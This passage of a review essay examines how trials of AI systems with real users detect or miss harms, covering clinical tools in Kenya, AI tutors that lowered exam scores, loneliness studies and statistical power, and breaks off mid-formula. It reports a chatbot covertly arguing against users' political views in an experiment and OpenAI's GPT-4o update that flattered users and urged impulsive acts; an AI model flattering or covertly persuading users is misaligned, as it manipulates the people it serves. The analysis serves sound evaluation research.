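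This too was a laboratory study, and the researchers promote their method, which they call Joint Activity Testing. They choose cases in which the AI does well, moderately or badly, and measure people's performance on each kind. For rare errors, this has an advantage over a field trial, because researchers in a working hospital might wait months for enough misleading predictions, and each would put a real patient at risk. But the experiment cannot show how often such predictions occur, or whether a colleague or an alarm would correct the nurse in time.

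*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field trial in 16 Kenyan clinics run by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there. In the trial, 103 officers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that checks an officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The tool used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). The officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025.

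*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier quality-improvement study at Penda, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey thought it had improved the care they gave.

The randomised trial confirmed part of this. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits more often judged the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But the trial found no clear benefit on its main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics; one clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but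 the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

The tool may still have a modest benefit. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The model costs about four US cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, each failure avoided costs $8 in computing, not counting the cost of building and running the tool. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public that a child "would have just gone home" without an alert from the tool; a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. The tool may help in such cases, but too rarely for the effect to show up in a trial where about 98% of patients in either group do well.

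Better notes might not lead to better health for several reasons. Officers fully followed the AI's advice on only 19.5% of the 1,000 serious alerts that experts reviewed, although the experts rated 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about the alerts unjustified. Neither antibiotic prescribing nor the treatment of high blood pressure improved. Some officers may have corrected the note so that the software would accept it, without changing the patient's care.

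Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out a rare fatal error. Officers with AI identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes, 50% compared with 54%, but this was one of many comparisons and the difference may be due to chance.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Researchers have worried that chatbots could quietly change the political views of millions of users, and persuasion experiments support that concern. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political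 actions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI moved attitudes by 10 percentage points or more.

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers assign people to a conversation meant to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried something closer to daily life. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

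Eight weeks of covert argument by the chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. A forecast based on the open conversation would have overstated the covert effect about tenfold in SD.

Unlike the open chatbot, the covert one had to wait for the subject to arise and had to hide what it was doing. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails gives it few chances to discuss economic policy, so comparing the groups does not show whether the covert arguments were weak or merely rare. The distinction matters for other uses, because people who regularly discuss politics with a chatbot would give it many more chances.

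Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Their argument is convincing for a general assistant used over a couple of months, but less so for a campaign that pays people to talk to its chatbot, or for a chatbot that users seek out for political advice. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the superhuman persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world. But without a comparison group, a change of a point or two in public opinion would be almost impossible to trace to AI. The lack of visible cases is therefore weak evidence that the effect is small, and the field trial is much better evidence.

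### Which problems a better test could have caught

Some of the failures came from the models alone, and developers could have found them without recruiting participants. A tester can check whether a model gives opposite advice to two people with the same symptoms by sending it many versions of one complaint in everyday language, some with details missing. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, would supply the natural wording. Other problems depended on what users did, and the easiest suitable test varies with the problem.

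| Problem | What caused it | Cheapest test likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives inconsistent medical advice | The model | Many rewordings of the same complaint |
| Patients leave out symptoms or overlook the right suggestion | Communication between user and model | A laboratory study with members of the public |
| Nurses trust a wrong prediction | The user's response to the model's error | A laboratory study with deliberately chosen errors |
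| Pupils seldom ask the tutor for help | Pupils' habits and motivation | A few weeks of usage records from ordinary classes |
| Better clinical notes do not clearly improve health | Clinicians' decisions, and possibly too few failures to prevent | A randomised trial that follows patients |
| Covert persuasion has little effect | Few openings, weak covert arguments, or both | A randomised trial in daily use |

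The clearest harms appeared in the laboratory studies. Bean and colleagues found that people with chatbots were worse at naming conditions, and participants in the nursing experiment made large errors after seeing misleading predictions. The field trials in Tennessee, Kenya and daily conversation found smaller effects than earlier work had suggested, and no serious harm. In the Maryland trial, however, an AI assistant lowered college students' grades. Developers who never test their systems with users could therefore learn a lot from laboratory studies before anyone pays for a field trial.

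Laboratory studies, by contrast, can exaggerate both harms and benefits because they guarantee that people use the system. If a regulator had banned chatbots because one conversation could shift opinion by 21 points, it would have relied on a number far too high for ordinary use. A school district that bought Khanmigo because of the Harvard experiment would likewise have expected far too much.

Low use is also the easiest of these problems to detect. A district can put a tutor in a few ordinary classes for a month and count the messages before it pays for a longer trial. This follows Alicea and McCormick's advice to find out first whether people can use a tool at all.

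## How the choice of outcome can hide a harm

A count of messages shows whether pupils use a tutor, but not whether they learn from it. Even a randomised trial in real classrooms can mislead researchers if they record the wrong score. In a Turkish high school, an AI tutor raised one of the pupils' scores by 48% and lowered another score from the same lessons by 17%.

### One lesson, two scores

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran the Turkish trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in the autumn of 2023. About 50 classes had four 90-minute sessions each, which covered roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the teacher first went over a topic at the board, and pupils then worked through practice problems before sitting a closed-book exam without laptops. Each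 exam question was very similar in concept to a practice problem.

Only the practice period differed between the groups. Comparison classes had their textbooks and notes. Classes with "GPT Base" had a chat window much like ChatGPT's that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and contained the problem the pupil was working on. Classes with "GPT Tutor" had the same model with longer instructions, which included a rule to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers supplied the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

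| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI | Pupils' view of their own exam performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | (comparison) |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | No worse than the comparison group's |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | Better than the comparison group's |

The scores are out of 100, and those for the AI groups are the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that GPT Base was a success, because it raised them by 0.48 SD. On the exam, the same pupils scored 0.19 SD below the comparison group, a loss about three times the size of the average gain in the 141 education trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reanalysed.

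GPT Base's wrong answers don't seem to explain the loss, although they were common. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common message, it was right 51% of the time. The more often GPT Base used a faulty method on a practice problem, the worse its users did on that problem compared with pupils who had no AI. But how often it made such errors made no clear difference to the gap between the two groups on the matching exam question. Pupils were also no better at catching arithmetic errors than errors of method, although they knew arithmetic well. Both findings suggest that many pupils copied the answer without reading the reasoning.

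The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed almost all of the measured harm. Its estimated effect on exam scores is close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.11 SD to a gain of 0.08 SD. This rules out a loss as large as that from GPT Base, but not a loss of 0.06 SD. It also rules out more than a small benefit, even though these pupils more than doubled their practice scores. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from pupils. The trial can't show which of these two changes protected the pupils, though the signs of copying suggest it was withholding the solutions.

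Adults may be affected similarly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 engineers learned a new programming library, and those who had AI help scored 17% lower on comprehension and debugging than the rest.

### When homework stops predicting exam results

The Turkish pupils used AI in four lessons, with a teacher in the room. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) studied 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county who could take up AI on their own. It compared changes in the scores of pupils who started using AI with changes among those who never did. Between six and ten months after a pupil's first use, homework scores were 18% higher and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

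Homework is normally a reasonable proxy for learning, and among pupils without AI, those with better homework did better in exams. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the best homework did worst in exams. A teacher who relied on homework to identify struggling pupils would have overlooked the ones who were learning least. A proxy that worked before AI arrived may therefore no longer work.

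The study was not randomised, and pupils had to recall when they first used AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* also suggests that some pupils may have turned to AI because of an upheaval at home, such as parents leaving to work elsewhere, which would have hurt their grades anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils without AI had a drop of more than 20% over six months. Such events are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole loss, though they could explain part of it.

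The loss is 1.4 SD, which is unusually large for education research. This is partly because scores averaged over seven to nine subjects vary only about half as much as scores in one subject, so the same drop is larger when measured in SDs. In mathematics alone the loss was 0.84 SD, still more than four times the loss from GPT Base.

There is also a dispute about which comparison to use when reading these results. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than pupils without AI generally could. Users who spent as long as non-users had similar exam scores. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay about the study, quotes the Google researcher Blake Richards, who argued that AI is not really to blame because its users do as well or better for the same study time. The essay objects that comparing pupils with the same study time leaves out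 the main finding.

The objection is right for a school deciding whether to allow AI. If AI cuts practice from 60 minutes to 40 and each lost minute lowers a pupil's score by half a point, scores fall by ten points. Comparing only pupils who practised for 40 minutes would hide this loss, although AI caused it. Richards's comparison is more useful for finding a remedy, but Strömberg and colleagues caution that longer homework might not restore learning, because the pupils who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI.

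### An experiment in which unrestricted AI helped

AI that gives direct answers doesn't always lower unaided scores. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory 25 minutes to study an economics text before a test they took without AI. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those who had only the text. Students who had to read for ten minutes before they got the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the delay would help.

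Incentives may explain much of the contrast with Turkey, where practice scores counted towards pupils' grades, so copied answers earned marks. In Berlin, students had nothing to hand in and earned 25 cents for each correct test answer. Those with unrestricted access read for nearly six minutes on average before asking the tutor anything. The students' ages, the subject and the software also differed, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is correct, a laboratory study with no homework to copy will miss the harm even if its final test is good.

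The Berlin students' feelings were a poor guide to what they had learned. Those who had to wait for the tutor enjoyed preparing for the test 0.31 SD more than the students without AI, and they were more confident afterwards, with no clear gain in their scores. A developer that chose between the two versions by enjoyment would have picked the delayed one. (The two versions' difference in enjoyment was well within chance, and their difference in test scores was borderline.)

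Measures don't always disagree so sharply. In the Maryland trial, Liu and colleagues found a fall in grades but no rise in homework scores that could have hidden it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, reports that neither the measurement tool nor the length of a study significantly changed the estimated effect of AI. But it compares studies with different students and tools, which is weaker evidence than comparing two scores from the same pupils in the same lesson.

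### The ChatGPT update that users liked

A school can check homework scores against exams, but the maker of a general chatbot has no similar check and often relies on its users' approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

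OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which score the model's replies so that training can make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The company's offline tests, which don't involve users, generally had good results. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, employees who spend hours chatting with each new model, said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

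OpenAI weighed this vague unease against favourable numbers and released the update because users had responded well. It later called that decision "the wrong call". After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It gave no estimate of how many people the update had harmed.

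The A/B test had real users in their usual setting, but OpenAI judged the model by their ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. A rating reflects both how helpful a reply is and how pleasant it is to read. If an update lowers helpfulness by one point and raises pleasantness by three, the rating rises by two. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the misleading result.

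The ratings were also a poor independent check because OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback in training. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement about the update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Willison (2025), who writes a blog on AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. But a company that cancelled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. It would do better to measure the behavior that makes testers uneasy. For example, OpenAI could have had the model discuss the same question with two simulated users with opposite opinions, and counted how often it agreed with both. This test would have taken hours rather than weeks.

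OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in early test phase. Volunteers can describe problems that ratings miss, though they are probably keener on the product than most users.

### Choosing what to measure

If a system is meant to help people learn, the main outcome should be what they can do without it. In other cases, performance with the system matters more. If clinicians will always have an AI tool, for example, a trial should mainly measure how patients do when clinicians use it. It should also test clinicians without the tool to show what would happen if it failed.

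The timing of a measurement should match the benefit people expect. Pupils in Turkey took their exams straight after practising, so the results don't show the effect a month later. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students took a second test a week later, which is an easy improvement. In China, the loss on monthly exams reached its full size after about six months. On the entrance exams, which cover several years of work, the loss took two years to reach 18% and 24%. Later tests also have drawbacks, because participants drop out and members of the comparison group may start using AI themselves.

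Researchers also need evidence that doesn't depend on users noticing a problem. Turkish pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and the programmers in the trial of early-2025 tools thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. Exam papers, medical records and time logs avoid this kind of error. Researchers still need surveys to measure distress or loneliness, which they cannot observe directly, but a user who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may just report liking it.

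Organisers can name many harms in advance by asking how each useful feature might do damage. An algebra tutor that explains every step may replace practice, and an exam taken without the tutor would detect that. A chatbot that encourages people may encourage a bad decision, and testers can check for that by describing bad decisions to it. Being aware of a risk is not enough. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and were separately researching emotional reliance, but neither the discussions nor the research had led to a test that could stop the launch. For each harm they name, organisers need a measure, a limit and someone with the authority to halt the trial.

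No list of outcomes will include every harm, so participants and staff need an easy way to report problems nobody expected. Researchers can also read a random sample of conversations every week. A few reports rarely establish a cause, but the organisers can add the suspected harm to the outcomes measured in the next stage of the trial.

### The price of measuring many outcomes

A long list of outcomes produces false alarms. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the system has no effect. With one outcome, the risk of a false alarm is 5%. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is

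1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, has criticised a field experiment on policing that had about 40 outcome variables. With 40 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 87%. The risk is smaller in practice because real outcomes tend to move together, as homework and quiz scores do.

False alarms can also favour the developer, because half of them will look like benefits. If a product has no effect, a company that measures 20 independent outcomes still has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant benefit to advertise.

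Registering a trial publicly before it starts, or preregistration, makes false alarms easier to recognise. If researchers register one main outcome, they can test it at the full 5% level, and readers can distinguish it from results found later. Preregistration also makes it harder to hide a failed prediction, such as the one about delayed access in Berlin. In Turkey, Bastani and colleagues had registered simple comparisons of average scores, which put the exam loss from GPT Base at 11%. The better-known 17% comes from an analysis that adjusts for earlier grades and other differences. Both analyses show harm, but readers can see how much the estimate depends on the method.

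Even a trial that registered 20 main outcomes could miss a harm, because correcting for 20 tests makes each effect harder to detect. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 outcomes is tested at 0.25%. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%. But a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a given harm at the 5% threshold has only a 41% chance at 0.25%. Getting back to 80% takes about 90% more participants, which for an effect of 0.06 SD means roughly 8,300 people in each group instead of 4,400.

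A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive results that are false. Researchers rank their m results from the smallest p-value to the largest and compare the p-value in position k with 5% × k/m. Bastani and colleagues used such a correction to check whether their three groups were alike at the start. One of 13 background characteristics, attendance at a private training centre, differed with a p-value of 0.035. The correction raised this to 0.424, so the difference was no cause for concern.

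Strict corrections make sense when a company claims a benefit, but they are riskier when researchers are looking for harm, because missing a real harm may be far worse than investigating a false one. Researchers can instead run the trial in two stages. The first stage treats any significant harm among the 20 outcomes as provisional, and the second tests only those outcomes again, on new participants. If the system does nothing and the outcomes are independent, the chance that any of them shows significant harm in both stages is about 1%. But a real harm that each stage has an 80% chance of detecting will show up in both only 64% of the time. Making the second stage large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting it raises that to 76%.

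## Who is harmed when the average looks harmless

A trial can measure the right outcome and still miss a harm if its organisers report only the average. Suppose a chatbot raises the exam scores of 90% of its users by 0.10 SD and lowers those of the other 10% by 0.50 SD. The average effect is

0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.04 SD,

so the trial reports a small success. If a million students then get the chatbot, 100,000 of them lose half a standard deviation each, more than twice the loss from GPT Base in Turkey.

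Adding participants only makes the estimate of 0.04 SD more precise. Researchers also can't identify which students were harmed, because each student either has the chatbot or doesn't, and nobody sees the same student's result both ways. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows how much an experiment can reveal about the share of people harmed. For an outcome with two values, such as passing or failing an exam, if p₀ is the pass rate without the chatbot and p₁ is the pass rate with it, the share of students who would pass without the chatbot but fail with it lies between max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁). If 60% pass without it and 65% pass with it, that share could be anything from zero to 35%, since all of the 35% who fail with the chatbot might have passed without it.

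Information about the students can narrow that range, though a bigger trial cannot. Suppose half of them are strong and their pass rate rises from 80% to 95%, while the rate among the weaker half falls from 40% to 35%. The overall rates are still 60% and 65%, but the share of students harmed must now be between 2.5% and 22.5%. The chatbot must have harmed at least some of the weaker students.

### The same advice, different results

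Some unequal harms are visible in a system's output. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, cite skin-cancer detectors that are more accurate on lighter skin and speech recognition that is less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer can find such gaps before release by scoring each group separately. Raman and colleagues also want the organisations that deploy a system to evaluate it, because the way people use the output can cause further harm, for instance when a faulty transcript becomes a court record.

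A five-month field experiment in Kenya found a difference between users that scoring an AI assistant's output would probably have missed. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a randomly chosen group of 640 entrepreneurs access to a business assistant built on GPT-4, and compared them with the rest. They detected no average effect on revenues or profits. According to the published version, however, the assistant made owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

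The gap seems to come from which advice owners chose to follow, rather than from what the two groups asked or what advice they received. If an assistant suggests lower prices, more advertising and a new supplier, the owner still has to judge which suits the shop, and a reviewer who reads the conversation may find nothing wrong with any of them. The size of the loss is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper reported about 8%, and 640 people is a small sample for measuring a difference of roughly 0.20 SD between groups, so the pattern needs a second trial.

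Weaker performers also did worse in the trial of an AI assistant for teachers that FutureEd described, and the estimated losses at Maryland were larger among first-generation students. But one of the two tutors in Barshay's article may have helped struggling pupils, so organisers can't assume they know in advance which group will be harmed.

### Loneliness and heavy use of ChatGPT

It is harder to tell who is harmed when people choose how much to use a system. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which differed in whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics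 or whatever they liked. They measured participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

| Comparison | Result | What decided who was in which group |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | For the same time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent | Chance, but participants chose how long to talk |
| Personal or free conversation | For the same time spent, people with personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent | Chance, but participants chose how long to talk |
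| Heavier or lighter use | Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact | The participants |
| Before or after the four weeks | People were less lonely afterwards but also had less human contact | Nothing; every group had a chatbot |

Only the top two rows draw on random assignment, and even those comparisons are imperfect. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people with text, so comparing the two groups at six minutes a day matches ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users. The effects were also small, about 0.03 to 0.04 points for voice on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, and if lonely people dropped out of one version more often than another, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

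The finding about heavy use is a correlation. In a companion report from the same team, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that people who began with less human contact went on to use the chatbot slightly more (r = −0.09). Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, but they could not adjust for everything that happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot does no harm.

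It is still reasonable to worry about heavy users, because harm to them would be easiest to overlook. Most participants did little more than the required five minutes, while the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Phang and colleagues also ran automated checks for signs of emotional content on more than three million real conversations. Even among some 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed most of these signs, but a few showed them in over half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues warn that an average may hide effects on so few people, and they encourage researchers to study heavy users directly.

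### Later trials with better comparisons

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 British adults for four weeks of weekday conversations with one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They kept far more of their participants, about 91% of those who started. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health.

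Kirk and colleagues also tracked each person's weekly ratings. Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. That 23% includes people who used the cold versions, so warmth does not explain all of it. The warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 users, or 4%. A warm chatbot that discussed emotional topics produced one extra case for every 11 users, compared with a cold one that discussed politics. Weekly ratings cannot diagnose dependency, but they showed a pattern that the average health scores did not.

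Everyone in that trial also talked to a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or, in the comparison group, one day. The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. The benefit was larger for people who had held an account for longer, but not for people who had used AI for more hours a day.

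If heavy use made people lonely, we would expect heavy users to gain the most from stopping. The trial did not detect this, which fits the explanation that lonely people choose to use AI more, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The bonus for complying was also $80 in the two-week group but only $5.71 in the one-day group.

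Research on companion chatbots shows a similar contrast between surveys and trials. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing among users of Character.AI, but the users had chosen their own level of use, and only 439 of 1,182 answered again about a year later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for three weeks or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Users who wanted more social connection tended to see it as more human, and users who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. With only 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed harm to a minority.

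### Why a difference between groups is hard to prove

Suppose N people take part in a trial, half of them using the system, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is 2σ/√N. If the participants are split into two equal subgroups, such as men and women, each subgroup's effect is estimated from half as many people, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Because both estimates are uncertain, the standard error of the difference between them is larger by another factor of √2, which makes it 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect.

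The estimated difference between two equal subgroups has twice the standard error of the average effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. A trial therefore needs four times the sample to detect a subgroup difference as large as the average effect, and 16 times if the difference is half as large, as Andrew Gelman explained in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). For an average effect of 0.06 SD, the requirement rises from 4,400 people in each arm of the trial to about 17,600 for a difference of the same size, or 70,000 for one half as large. Only three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants in total.

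A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has about an 11% chance of detecting a difference between subgroups that is half as large. If it detects one, the estimate will be at least 2.8 times too large, because nothing smaller would be statistically significant. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* illustrates the same problem with a breast cancer trial that needs 120 patients in each group to test a treatment, but 449 to test whether the treatment works differently on low-grade and high-grade tumours.

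The rule is less discouraging when gains and losses cancel out, because the difference between subgroups may then be much larger than the average effect. In the example of the chatbot that hurts one student in ten, the effects on the two subgroups differ by 0.60 SD. A trial with about 480 people in each group could detect this difference, while detecting the average gain of 0.04 SD would take about 9,800 in each group. But the researchers would have to know which tenth of the students to compare with the rest.

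Researchers who don't know which groups might be harmed may be tempted to test every trait. Ten traits and five outcomes make 50 comparisons, so false alarms are even more likely than with a long list of outcomes alone. Data Colada caricatures a researcher who gets a disappointing result, splits the sample by the age of participants' fathers and then finds a significant effect.

Researchers also often compare groups by statistical significance instead of effect size. Suppose a chatbot lowers women's scores by 0.20 SD and men's by 0.15 SD, each with a standard error of 0.09. The loss is significant for women but not for men, yet the gap of 0.05 SD is well within chance, so warning only women would be a mistake. The proper check is an interaction test, which tests the gap itself. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* cites reviews in which 6% of medical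 trials from 2000 to 2003 reported such a test, and 27% of those from 2005 and 2006. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that in a small trial, a test that finds no gap can wrongly suggest that a treatment works equally well for everyone.

### Planning for the people who may lose

The simplest remedy is to name a few subgroups before the trial begins and predict which of them will do worse. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* uses both criteria, along with the interaction test, to judge whether a subgroup finding is credible. For an AI tutor, the obvious subgroups are pupils with low and high earlier grades. For a companion chatbot, they are people who are lonely at the start and people who are not. Organisers should not define subgroups by how much people use the system during the trial, because that brings back the problem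 of heavy use.

*What is the effect of a decision aid in potentially vulnerable parents?* describes a medical trial whose organisers specified their subgroup tests in advance and aimed for 950 patients, enough for a 99% chance of detecting the expected average effect on parents' knowledge. But a trial with 99% power to detect an average effect has only about 57% power to detect a difference of the same size between the effects in two equal subgroups.

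Organisers can also recruit a larger share of vulnerable people than a random sample would contain. Suppose one user in ten is severely lonely. A trial of 2,000 typical users includes 200 lonely people, 100 in each group, and can reliably detect a harm to them only if it is about 0.40 SD or more. If half of the 2,000 are lonely, the threshold falls to about 0.18 SD. The organisers must then weight the results to match the real population. Otherwise, in the example at the start of this section, a sample with equal numbers of gainers and losers would show an average loss of 0.20 SD, although the average across all users is a gain of 0.04 SD.

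When no single trial can recruit enough people, researchers can pool several. Ten trials of 1,000 typical users each would include about 1,000 severely lonely people. Comparing lonely users with others within each trial and then combining the differences works best, because a trial of lonely people and a trial of students would also differ in many other ways. The teams led by Fang, Kirk and Zhao have made a start, perhaps unintentionally, by using versions of the same questionnaires on loneliness and social ties. But they compared voice with text, warm chatbots with cold ones, and AI use with a break from it, so pooling their results would not answer any single question. For pooling to work, companies would have to run comparable trials and share the data on individuals.

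If nobody predicted a subgroup finding, *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends a new randomised trial large enough to test it in that subgroup. Neither pooling nor searching old data can establish whether such a finding is real. In a staged trial, the next stage can serve as the new trial.

### Leaving out children and people who are ill

Field trials often exclude the people most likely to be hurt. Fang et al. and Kirk et al. enrolled only adults, and Phang et al. acknowledge that they did not directly study vulnerable users. The case for excluding them is that a child or someone with severe depression may be harmed more by a bad chatbot and may be less able to recognise the harm and stop using it.

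Excluding these people from a trial protects them only if they can't get the product elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions. In their trial, participants could press a button in any conversation to end the session and alert the researchers. A teenager who downloads a companion at home has no such supervision, and nobody is comparing that teenager with a similar one who doesn't use one.

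The objection is much stronger when a product is new and its developer can keep it from children, for example because only clinics can supply it. It would be sensible to withhold the product from anyone left out of the trial until a later trial includes them. Developers could first test the chatbot's replies to imagined people in crisis, then run a trial with healthy adults, and only then recruit older teenagers or patients, with closer supervision and stricter limits for stopping. Trials with children also require deciding who can consent for them.

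Even a supervised trial of an unproven chatbot may be too dangerous for someone at risk of suicide. If many such people already use a product, researchers can randomly offer some of them a safer version, or a break like the one in Zhao's trial, so that nobody is exposed to a new chatbot just for research. A break has its own risks for people who depend on the chatbot. In Kirk's trial, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Researchers would therefore need to offer other support before taking the chatbot away.

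## Harms that appear only with many users or over a long time

A trial that includes the people most at risk can still be too small or too short to show what happens to them. Some harms are too rare to appear in a small trial, and others, such as the loss of a skill, build up over months or years. A system can also burden people who don't use it, or become harmful only after employers, criminals and its own users have adapted to it. Enrolling more people mainly helps detect the rare harms.

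### How many people it takes to detect a rare harm

If a harm strikes each user with probability p, a trial with n users has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

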